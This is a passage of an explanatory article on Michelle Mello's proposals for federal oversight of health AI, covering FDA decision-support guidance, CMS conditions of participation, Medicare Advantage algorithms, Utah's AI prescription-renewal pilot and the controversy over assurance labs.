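# Michelle Mello's proposals for federal oversight of health AI beyond FDA device rules

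## Which health AI tools does Mello say the FDA cannot reach?

Michelle Mello is a professor of health policy at Stanford's School of Medicine and a professor of law at Stanford Law School. For more than two decades she has studied patient safety and how law and policy shape medical care. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care*, she also co-leads the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI at Stanford Medicine, which looks for risks and ethical problems in AI tools that Stanford Health Care is considering using. Since 2023 Mello has argued in journal articles, congressional testimony and interviews that much health AI is beyond the FDA's reach, and that the government should use other means to oversee the hospitals and insurers that deploy it.

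The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the safety and effectiveness of drugs, vaccines and medical devices, including some software. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Another HHS agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), runs Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and oversees Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

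### How device law treats software

The FDA's power over health software comes from medical device law, whose basic framework dates from 1976. A product, including software, is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate disease. Many devices need the FDA's permission before they go on sale. The most common form is clearance, which requires the maker to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market.

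In December 2016 Congress took some software out of the definition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA webinar, list five kinds of function that the 21st Century Cures Act excluded: administrative support for a health care facility, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. It escapes device law only if it meets four criteria, which appear in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance:

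1. The maker does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The software displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or offers one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
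4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

A tool has to meet all four criteria to fall outside device law. Congress also let the HHS secretary return a decision support tool to device law by formal order, after notice and comment, if the secretary finds it reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

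A program that reads a head scan to tell whether a stroke was caused by a blocked vessel or by bleeding counts as a device because it analyses a medical image, however fully it explains its result to the doctor. The FDA also treats a program as a device if it examines an abnormality in an image and offers a prioritised list of possible diagnoses rather than a single diagnosis.

A program that uses patients' records to score their risk of heart disease, so that a clinic can rank them, is a harder case. Weight, smoking history, a blood pressure reading and a single laboratory result are all ordinary medical information, not images or continuous signals. The maker can probably meet the requirement for independent review by describing the inputs, the data behind the algorithm, the validation results and any values missing for the patient. The difficulty is the word "recommendations", which the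 FDA reads as covering software that gives a clinician options to weigh, but not software that delivers a specific diagnostic or treatment output. In practice, whether a risk score counts as a specific output has changed over the years.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 guidance

The FDA issued a first draft of its reading in December 2017 and a revised draft in September 2019. Scott Gottlieb, FDA commissioner from 2017 to 2019 and now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the policy of those years as fairly permissive in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). By his account, tools stayed outside regulation if they explained their recommendations, or if they gave clinicians information without explicitly recommending treatment.

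The final guidance of September 2022 was stricter. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes its most disputed sentence, which classed any "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" as a specific output. That made the record-ranking program a device, however well its maker explained it. Software that gave a clinician one answer instead of a list was also a device. The FDA also gave weight to automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on computer output and miss its errors, and to the lack of time to catch those errors. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

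Gottlieb made the main case against any wider role for the FDA in February 2025. He argued that AI is most useful when it sits inside the electronic medical record and combines laboratory results, imaging reports and consultation notes. Under the 2022 interpretation, such a tool might become a device merely because it combined many sources or was good enough that clinicians would tend to accept its analysis. Record vendors had already left analytical features out of their products to avoid FDA review, and he expected them to do the same with AI. He cited a study in which ChatGPT-4 reasoned better than the participating physicians, but access to it did not significantly improve their decisions, partly because they had to open it in a separate portal. He proposed letting vendors sell these tools if they met FDA criteria for design and validation, then checking the tools against evidence from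 real use.

Gottlieb overstates some of this. He suggested that one AI feature could turn an entire record system into a device, but the FDA assesses software function by function, and a product can have both exempt and regulated functions. His evidence for the lost tools is also his own account of how vendors behave, without a count. Still, the incentive he describes is real enough, because a vendor that is unsure whether a feature is exempt or regulated can easily avoid the risk by leaving it out.

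On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its 2022 guidance, giving critics much of what they wanted. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. It reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction. The FDA removed the sentence about risk scores and now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still intends to oversee the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data of no established relevance. Alarms for sepsis or stroke also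 remain devices.

Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. It differs from an exemption because the heart-risk program is still legally a device. The FDA has chosen to leave it alone but, as Gonzalez and Newberger note, could reverse that decision later.

How many tools the change exempts from FDA review depends partly on how makers read the agency's examples. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, judge that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take patients' histories could now reach clinics without FDA sign-off, which the tools probably needed before. The FDA says it still treats time-critical software as a device, but the physician Sumant Ranji notes in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that the agency's examples of tools it will leave alone include ones that recommend antibiotics or intravenous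 fluids, decisions that can be urgent for hospital patients. Gonzalez and Newberger think the agency used to be too conservative about low-risk software, but they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a badly validated risk score can mislead a doctor.

### Mello's two complaints

In *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, her testimony to a House health subcommittee on 3 September 2025, Mello (2025) said that most health care AI tools "aren't cleared by the FDA, and can't be" under the agency's present authority. She added that many of these tools matter for patient safety and the quality of care. She testified four months before the guidance changed. Most of her testimony was about trust as a condition for hospitals to adopt AI, and her recommendation about the FDA was the last of four.

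She gave no count, but "most" is plausible. She said in the same testimony that the largest area of AI use in health care is administrative work, such as taking notes during clinic visits. Congress removed administrative support from the device definition in 2016. Some of that software can still determine who gets care and how soon. Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) gives the examples of operating-room scheduling and prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves a treatment before agreeing to pay for it. Neither usually goes through FDA review. Many of the hundreds of thousands of health apps that companies sell directly to consumers as low-risk wellness products don't go through it either.

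Mello's "can't be" is less exact for decision support. She is right about the tools that lie outside the statute, but the FDA could review the heart-risk program now if it chose to, as it could have under the 2022 guidance. The remedies differ because a new commissioner can withdraw enforcement discretion, whereas scheduling software will stay out of the FDA's reach until Congress changes the definition of a device.

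Mello also criticizes how the FDA reviews the tools it does cover. She told the subcommittee that the standards and procedures for clearing a device often fit AI badly, because one tool may have hundreds of clinical uses and may keep learning and changing after it reaches the market. Clearance compares a product, as it stands on the day of review, with an older product that has a similar purpose. A tool with hundreds of uses has no obvious older product for comparison, and the review may reveal little about later versions.

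The FDA has since conceded much of this. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which composes new text or images on request. In a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency accepts that its usual method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large". As an alternative, it suggests assessing competency in a way loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated.

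Adrienne Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, explains how the scheme might work in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The FDA would place each function on two scales. One runs from software that only informs, through software that directs or takes action under a professional's supervision, to software that acts with full autonomy. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A maker would then test the device against standard benchmarks and confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for instance by running the tool on real cases without letting its output affect care. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical of that trade-off because she says the agency has offered it for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to go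 through with it.

None of this is policy yet. In the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it does not address whether the ideas fall within its existing legal powers. Lenz thinks those for monitoring after sale may need new ones. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts among some legal experts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. By early November the FDA had hundreds of responses and still planned to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

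Mello told the House that the FDA's authority "doesn't go far enough" in some areas and that in others it burdens developers with an antiquated framework. She asked Congress to fix both problems by modernising the agency's authority over software. The two aims are compatible, because a new statute could let the FDA examine more kinds of software while requiring less of most of it. Mello and Gottlieb hold fairly similar views on the burdens.

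Mello and Gottlieb disagree about how far clinicians can serve as the safeguard. Gottlieb would exempt a tool from review before sale as long as it adds to what a doctor knows and does not make the decision itself. Mello doubts that busy staff reliably catch a machine's mistakes, and she pointed out that hospitals buy AI note-taking tools because their clinicians are short of time. The study that Gottlieb cites doesn't settle the disagreement. Its physicians seem to have made too little use of a good tool, which is the reverse of automation bias, and they were using it outside the medical record. Both Mello and Gottlieb need evidence of how doctors behave when the advice appears inside the record all day.

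### Beyond the FDA

Six months before the House hearing, Mello had been more pessimistic about the prospects for any federal action. In *Regulation of Health and Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, she and Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School wrote that health AI tools grow in "a liminal regulatory space", falling between agencies and often outside the laws on medical products, privacy, research and quality of care. They saw the federal government pulling back. President Trump had rescinded a 2023 executive order on AI governance, and the administration had carried out mass firings in the FDA's digital health unit. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of the Viewpoint, they expected the gap to be filled by lawsuits, by private contracts in which developers and health care organisations settle who is responsible for errors, and by state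 laws, some of them unlikely to prevent much harm.

As forecast, the January 2026 guidance reduced federal oversight. Mello's testimony to the House suggests that contracts are a doubtful substitute. She said the law lets developers disclaim liability and warranties when they license their tools, so a contract may only shift the risk to the hospital.

On 13 October 2025 *JAMA* published a report by Mello and others that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 60 leaders in medicine, law, policy and industry. Mello and her co-authors wanted the FDA and other federal agencies to have a larger, better-coordinated role, and patients, clinicians and developers to be involved throughout a tool's life. They also called for quicker ways to measure a tool's effects in real settings, and a national data network similar to Sentinel, which the FDA uses to monitor the safety of medical products. They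 pointed out that even when a clinical tool goes through FDA clearance, its maker does not always have to show that patients do better, a problem Mello had barely touched on in her House testimony. Oversight is now mostly about process and safety checks, Mello said on the report's release, and "not about whether these tools actually improve health". If that is right, extending the current clearance process to thousands more tools would still not show whether they improve health.

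In January 2026, Utah acted on its own and began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. Associations of physicians and pharmacists objected that AI should not be making care decisions. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Mello (2026) argued that the idea deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". She wrote that many patients struggle to see a doctor for a renewal, and that doctors who handle requests by email do so without pay.

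Mello credited Utah's prescription renewal pilot with safeguards. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the agent's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, and complex cases go to a clinician. But she worried that little information existed on how well the system performed before launch. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that nobody had planned an independent evaluation or the publication of Doctronic's own findings. She was also concerned about who would be blamed for harm, since the company's terms of service disclaim liability. And doctors often use renewal visits to catch up on preventive care, which patients may miss if they renew through the AI.

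The Utah commentary extends Mello's argument beyond software that only gives advice. The 2016 exemption covers tools that support a professional who makes the decision. Doctronic's agent deals with patients directly and, once the review period ends, renews their prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The FDA's guidance classes software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and Ranji thought in January 2026 that a program doing clinical tasks in place of a clinician would seem to be one too. Yet the FDA had not sought to regulate Doctronic's agent. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cohen and two other scholars have questioned the pilot's legality and efficacy, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. The problem here may be that the FDA has left the agent to a state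 and a contract, rather than that it lacks statutory authority.

In Mello's view, a stricter FDA would not be enough, because even the 2022 guidance left scheduling and billing software untouched. But she leaves the design of a better law almost entirely open. She did not tell the House which excluded tools should come under the FDA, or what should replace clearance for a product with hundreds of uses. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports a more specific proposal that Gottlieb has since made. He wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, so that it is neither treated as a commercial device nor left unregulated. Such rules would suit a place like Stanford, but would not help a small community hospital that buys its software from a vendor.

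## What would she have Medicare require of hospitals and insurers?

Mello wants federal rules for the organisations that use health AI as well as for the software. An accurate algorithm can still harm patients if hospital staff have no time to check its output, and a review of the software alone would not reveal that risk.

Mello, Shah and Char (2023) set out an early version of this view in *President Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, published in *JAMA* on 30 November 2023, a month after the order. They discussed the responsibilities that health care organisations were taking on for governing AI. The order, which is no longer in force, told agencies to enforce existing laws on discrimination, privacy and deceptive practices, and those laws still apply. According to Stanford Health Policy's summary of the article, Mello and her co-authors warned that hospitals and insurers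 "could find themselves in the bullseye of law-enforcement efforts". Mello later cited the article for a more specific point, that each organisation is best placed to find the problems that arise when it fits a tool into its own routines.

Mello developed the argument before the Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare and Medicaid, on 8 February 2024. Her written testimony, *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools* (Mello, 2024), compared health AI to driving. Car design standards alone do not prevent accidents, because safety also depends on roads, driver licensing and traffic rules. Her medical example was language models that summarise clinic visits and draft replies to patients' emails. Developers trust doctors and nurses to edit those drafts carefully, but Mello doubted that they would, given automation bias and their limited time. A standard for the model's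 accuracy would not be enough, since the same error rate is more dangerous in a clinic where nobody reads the drafts.

She asked Congress to do five things:

1. Require health care organisations to have robust processes, including ethical review, for deciding whether a planned use of AI meets certain standards.
2. Fund a network of assurance labs, shared laboratories that would develop standards and help poorer organisations to evaluate tools.
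3. Require developers to disclose the information that a consensus-based body, such as an assurance lab, considers essential for judging a tool's safety and ethics.
4. Work with CMS on further guidance about how private Medicare plans may use algorithms in coverage decisions.
5. Give CMS, the FDA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other relevant agencies clear authority to adopt standards for all types of health AI, and to make the organisations they regulate follow them.

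### A condition of Medicare payment

Medicare and Medicaid pay a hospital only if it meets CMS's conditions of participation, which are health and safety requirements on matters such as nursing and infection control. Mello would have CMS use these conditions to require every participating hospital and clinic to have an AI governance process, consisting of a procedure for vetting any tool that affects patient care before staff use it and a plan for monitoring it afterwards. Inspectors would check this process along with the other requirements. CMS already relies on the Joint Commission, an independent non-profit that is the main accreditor of US hospitals, for much of this inspection work. A hospital that failed would have to correct the problem or eventually risk losing its Medicare income, which few hospitals could survive without.

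The condition would apply whether or not a tool is legally a device, so it would cover operating-room scheduling software as well as programs that read scans. It would not cover everything the FDA leaves unregulated, however, because ordinary doctors' practices and companies that sell health apps directly to consumers have no conditions of participation.

Mello thinks Congress shouldn't write detailed standards into law, because nobody knows what the best ones will be in two years. She wants the government to bring experts together to agree on standards, and then wants agencies to require compliance with them. Keeping those standards current may be harder than she suggested. A federal regulation can adopt only a particular edition of an outside standard, and CMS has to make a new rule to update it. It held hospitals to the 2000 edition of a private fire safety code until 2016, when it moved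 them to the 2012 edition. A short condition that left the details to accreditors would avoid some of that delay, but it would also let private bodies decide much of what hospitals must do.

Her precedent is the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with human subjects. The rule leaves ethical review of federally funded studies to research institutions, which must have a board that examines the risks to participants before a study begins and monitors it afterwards. Mello argues that this requirement made institutions invest in ethical review, and that a similar one would make them invest in reviewing AI. However, many hospitals taking part in the same study used to have their own boards review it, and since 2020 the rule has required most such studies to use a single board. The same duplication would occur if thousands of hospitals each vetted the same commercial AI tool.

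### Stanford's review process

Mello cites Stanford Health Care, which treats more than a million patients a year, as evidence that a hospital can do this. Its reviewers assess every AI tool proposed for use there. Data scientists evaluate how clinically useful the tool is and how well it performs in different groups of patients. Mello's team of ethicists interviews clinicians, developers and patients to learn what matters to them and what worries them. A committee of senior executives then decides whether to deploy the tool.

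Mello told the Senate that, with little effort, the reviewers find risks, mismatched expectations and questionable assumptions that neither they nor the designers had thought about. She said their recommendations might halt deployment in some cases. In September 2025, she told the House that the recommendations usually do not halt deployment, but lead to better plans for monitoring the tool and training its users.

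She gave neither committee any numbers. *Standing on FURM Ground* (2024), a paper by Callahan and colleagues at Stanford that she cited to the House, covers six assessments, after which two of the tools had moved into planning and implementation. Six assessments are too few to show how often the process stops a tool, and a project can also stall for other reasons, such as cost. Mello offered no evidence in either testimony that the reviews improved outcomes for patients. She described the process as scalable and exportable, but Stanford already employed the data scientists, and a university grant had supported the ethical review work.

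### Algorithms in Medicare Advantage

Mello asked the senators not to forget Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance plans that Medicare pays to cover its beneficiaries. Some plans had used an algorithm marketed by NaviHealth when deciding whether to pay for older patients' care after a hospital stay. She said human reviewers were supposed to consider the algorithm's output and make the final decision themselves, but they had little discretion to overrule it.

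CMS had already issued a rule requiring plans to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a medical professional review those decisions. Mello thought the rule's main terms were unclear. A plan could say that it only "uses" an algorithm when the algorithm in effect makes the decision. The rule also did not specify how free a reviewer must be to disagree with the algorithm, or whether an algorithm must include facts such as a patient's social support to account for individual circumstances.

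Mello wanted CMS to oversee both algorithms that use AI and those that don't. In written answers to senators, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), she cited a lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied with the help of an algorithm. She called this "human review in name only". The algorithm did not use AI, so a rule confined to AI would not cover it.

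She urged Congress and CMS to set concrete standards, but mostly raised questions about what those standards should say. She asked what insurers must disclose about the factors an algorithm considers, and whether any factors should be required or prohibited. She also asked how an insurer should test whether the algorithm works as well for its own patients as the developer claimed, and when a reviewer should have to contact the patient's family or care team before confirming a denial. She did not suggest a minimum time for review. Such a rule might achieve little, since a reviewer can take five minutes and still have no real freedom to disagree. CMS could learn more from how often reviewers overrule the algorithm. Mello also urged CMS to proceed with the plan audits it had announced that month.

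CMS did not add the detail she wanted. Skilled Nursing News reported in *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans’ AI Use* (2025) that the agency's rule for the 2026 plan year left out AI provisions it had earlier proposed. Five months later Mello went beyond guidance and asked the House to make health insurers, like hospitals, show that they have an AI governance process that meets certain standards. Conditions of participation do not apply to insurers, so CMS would have to impose this requirement through its contracts with Medicare Advantage plans. It has no such contracts with most employers' health plans.

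### Does CMS need new authority?

Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, HHS can use existing federal authority to regulate AI safety* reports that Lee Fleisher, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Pennsylvania and former chief medical officer of CMS, and Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos of Duke argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2024 that CMS need not wait for Congress. In their view, the conditions of participation already require hospitals to have policies on AI, including the qualifications of its users and the duties of those who monitor its safety. CMS and the accreditors can already investigate an unexpected death or serious injury, whatever technology was involved, and CMS can order a remedial plan. The two would leave the assessment of the algorithms themselves to the FDA and other bodies.

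Mello cited their article in support of her proposal in 2025, so she and they probably disagree less about what CMS may do than about how likely a new rule would be to survive a lawsuit. She had told the Senate that courts increasingly expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency acts on matters of vast social and economic significance, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court relied on it in 2022 when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources without clearer permission from Congress. Opponents of an AI rule for thousands of hospitals could raise the same objection.

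In June 2024, less than five months after the Senate hearing, the Supreme Court weakened agencies' legal position. For 40 years, under *Chevron*, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive. If hospitals challenged an AI condition, CMS could no longer win merely by showing that its reading of the statute was reasonable.

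CMS would still have good arguments. Medicare law lets the HHS secretary set any further requirements the secretary finds necessary for hospital patients' health and safety, and under *Loper Bright* Congress can still give an agency this kind of discretion. In January 2022 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let CMS require Covid-19 vaccination for staff at facilities paid by Medicare and Medicaid, though on the same day it blocked a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers generally. Requiring hospitals to check their software seems closer to ordinary hospital regulation than the vaccination rule was. Mello's caution applies more strongly to detailed rules on what an algorithm may contain, or to standards that cover every type of health AI. A new statute could also require a reluctant CMS to act, whereas the existing one only permits it to.

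Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have proposed another route, through the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). CMS uses this law to certify laboratories that test blood, tissue and other human specimens. The FDA reviews many of the test kits, while CLIA governs the laboratory's staff and quality control, with stricter rules for more complex tests. Before reporting results from most new tests, a laboratory must verify that the tests perform properly on its own premises. For many tests, it must also analyse samples without knowing the correct results, and an outside body grades its answers.

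CLIA makes the same division between product and user that Mello wants, but it measures results, while she mostly asks for a process. Hospitals could similarly run their AI tools on a standard set of cases for an outside body to grade. Even a perfect score, though, would not show whether busy doctors catch the tool's mistakes in practice, which is the problem Mello started from. CLIA also covers the examination of material from the human body. That might include software that reads a tissue slide, but it hardly describes a program that predicts falls from patients' records. Congress would therefore probably have to amend the law or write a parallel one.

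### The cost to small hospitals

An AI condition would fall hardest on small hospitals, whichever law CMS used. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Such hospitals are more likely to buy finished software and trust the vendor's assurances, and may be unable to afford an independent bias audit. The paper reports that among hospitals that use AI, 61% had checked accuracy locally and 44% had tested for bias with their own data. The 61% figure seems to conflict with Mello's statement to the House that most health care organisations do little vetting, although the process she has in mind involves much more than an accuracy check.

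At the Senate hearing, Mark Sendak, a physician at Duke who co-leads a network called Health AI Partnership, agreed that Medicare could make hospitals adopt good practices, but said that guard rails serve only the few organisations already able to use AI. Most others, he said, have thin or negative margins and depend entirely on their record vendors for technical expertise. He wanted Congress to pay for technical help, infrastructure and training. Congress had done something similar 15 years earlier, when it funded electronic records and 62 regional centres to help poorer providers install them.

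Mello largely accepted this. In her written answers, she said that small rural hospitals could not realistically become expert in AI any time soon, even if the government gave them money. She thought they should decide for themselves how to train staff and fit a tool into their work, and that larger organisations such as the assurance labs should do much of the rest. Her condition of participation therefore depends heavily on her request for funding. Without outside help, a small hospital could comply by filling in forms or by giving up AI tools, although Mello wants more hospitals to adopt them. CMS could reduce the burden by requiring less for tools further from patient care.

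### What CMS and the Joint Commission have done

The Joint Commission has since built much of what Mello described, on a voluntary basis. In 2024 she suggested that its certificate for the responsible use of health data could be a model for one on AI. The Joint Commission (2025) announced in June that it would develop guidance and a certification programme with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit organisation founded by clinicians. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, the guidance they published in September, calls for a formal governance structure, local testing before deployment and continued monitoring afterwards.

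The Joint Commission's voluntary AI certification opened in early June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and evaluation, and transparency and training. It certifies organisations rather than products, consistent with Mello's approach, and any health care organisation may apply. In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, Olsen (2026) reports that the Joint Commission's leaders say they designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. That August, Hughes (2026) reported in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that the first recipient was a large New Jersey system that had been refining its AI governance for years. A voluntary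 scheme is likely to attract the best-prepared organisations first, although they need it least.

Radiology is following a similar course. The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation programme that will evaluate how imaging facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

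None of this is yet a condition of Medicare payment. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission had not added its AI guidance to the accreditation standards that hospitals' billing depends on. They still expect the guidance to matter in court, because judges may consult it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. That could pressure hospitals without any action by CMS, but only after a patient has been harmed and sued.

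CMS does not appear to have proposed an AI condition of participation by early December 2026. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that HHS officials said in June that the health sector wanted federal help with governance and with evaluating tools. But on 5 November CMS proposed cutting its requirements for all 21 types of provider it pays, including hospitals. It expects the cuts to save about $320 million and 3.26 million hours of staff time a year (Gayed, 2026, *CMS Wants to Stop Making Nursing Home Buyers Tear Out Old Rooms*). An agency trying to reduce hospitals' paperwork is unlikely to order them to set up AI committees and keep monitoring records, even if it already has the power to do so.

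## Who should test AI tools, and what should developers disclose?

To vet its AI tools, a hospital needs someone able to test them and honest information from their developers. In February 2024, Mello asked the Senate for assurance labs and developer disclosure to meet these needs.

### A national network of testing labs

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues had proposed the labs in *JAMA* a few weeks before Mello testified, in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024). Nigam Shah is chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and has written with Mello. John Halamka is president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the Mayo Clinic's technology arm. Shah and his colleagues argued that health care had plenty of advice on how to evaluate AI but no public, nationwide way of applying it to real products. A literature search described in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your Algorithm Ready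 for Prime Time* (2024) found more than 200 suggestions on how to report an algorithm's performance.

Shah and his co-authors wanted a public-private partnership to set up the network. The labs would test models by methods the field had agreed on and publish reports, for hospitals everywhere to use, on how each model performed over time, in different populations and at different sites. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the proposal also discussed alternatives, including government-run labs, commercial labs and help for developers to test their products locally. It recommended starting small, with a few labs trying different approaches.

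The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose leaders wrote the article, set out to build the network. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the members that would host labs. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported that CHAI's chief executive, the physician Brian Anderson, expected about 30 labs in 2024 and promised to publish their report cards in an open registry. CHAI wanted the labs to assess the costs and benefits of acting on a model's output as well as its accuracy, given limits such as how many clinicians are free to respond.

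There is a good case for sharing the work of testing AI tools. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*, published in January 2025, describes a Yale study of six systems that warn clinicians when a patient is about to deteriorate. A supercomputer ran the data for several days, and the products differed hugely in performance. Few hospitals could repeat that test before choosing a product. Even at Stanford, Shah said, auditing just two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours over eight to ten months.

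But a shared test can go out of date. The same article describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, so that doctors remember to discuss their wishes. During the pandemic it became 7 percentage points worse at this, which a lab report from 2019 would not have shown, and it failed hundreds of times to prompt the conversation.

Mello proposed that the labs carry out technical evaluations, such as bias assessments, for organisations that could not do their own, while each hospital would examine how a tool fits its workflow. For example, a lab might find that a sepsis alert is less accurate for one group of patients, but only hospital staff would know whether the night nurses have time to respond to it.

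After the hearing, Senator Grassley asked Mello about paying for AI in rural health care, and Senator Cornyn asked about the risks of imposing IT requirements that small providers cannot meet. She gave both the same answer, printed in the Senate Finance Committee's record. She asked Congress to fund the labs adequately, but said that even with testing, many rural hospitals would have no spare money for tools that improve care without bringing in revenue or cutting costs. She suggested grants, tax credits or higher payments from Medicare and other insurers, and she opposed any arrangement that would add an AI surcharge to patients' bills. She didn't estimate what the labs or the subsidies would cost.

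### Who would control the labs?

Republicans in Congress objected early. At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa pointed out that Google and Microsoft were founding members of CHAI, and that the Mayo Clinic, which employed some of CHAI's leaders, had more than 200 AI deployments. "It does not pass the smell test," she said. The following month, Republican lawmakers told the FDA that its work with CHAI would create a "clear conflict of interest" in how standards are set, according to a newsletter from the health news site STAT (Aguilar, 2024). Two senior HHS officials who held non-voting seats on CHAI's board resigned from them in July.

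In late 2024 Miller-Meeks and Representatives Jay Obernolte, Brett Guthrie and Dan Crenshaw wrote to HHS. According to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, they were troubled by the prospect of "fee-based assurance labs which would be comprised of companies that compete". They predicted regulatory capture, in which an industry's established firms come to control its regulation, and questioned whether HHS had the legal authority to create such labs.

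Halamka had said in March that Mayo already had an assurance lab, which tested both commercial algorithms and Mayo's own. This creates a conflict of interest, because a start-up might have to submit its product to Mayo for a grade even if it competed with one of Mayo's. Incumbents would have an advantage even if all the testing were fair, because a testing fee and a few months' delay would matter little to Microsoft but could put a young company out of business.

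Coleman (2024), in *Healthcare AI Regulation*, a paper for the conservative Paragon Health Institute, made a similar but broader argument. He wanted oversight to stay with agencies that already have experience in health care, and wanted them to have the staff and expertise to do it. He also warned that delaying a better product can harm patients, as can releasing a faulty one too early. Paragon has since backed a narrower scheme for the riskier AI devices. Makers would periodically rerun tests on existing data, and health systems would pool their results in registries that could reveal a decline in performance. This would be more likely than a single laboratory test to catch a failure like the one at Pennsylvania, but it wouldn't cover software that isn't a device.

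CHAI says in its defence that it never meant to be a gatekeeper. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare, in *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, that people mistake CHAI's interest in transparency for an attempt to act as a "quasi-regulatory entity", and that it dealt with the government only when the government asked. CHAI also required conflict-of-interest disclosures before certifying a testing organisation.

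Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The claim that CHAI's work is voluntary fits CHAI's plan better than Mello's, because her Senate proposal would have legally required developers to disclose whatever a body such as an assurance lab considered essential. If competitors ran that body, they would be writing binding rules for one another. Public funding would have eased the concern about fees, but Mello did not say who should govern the labs.

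### The end of the plan

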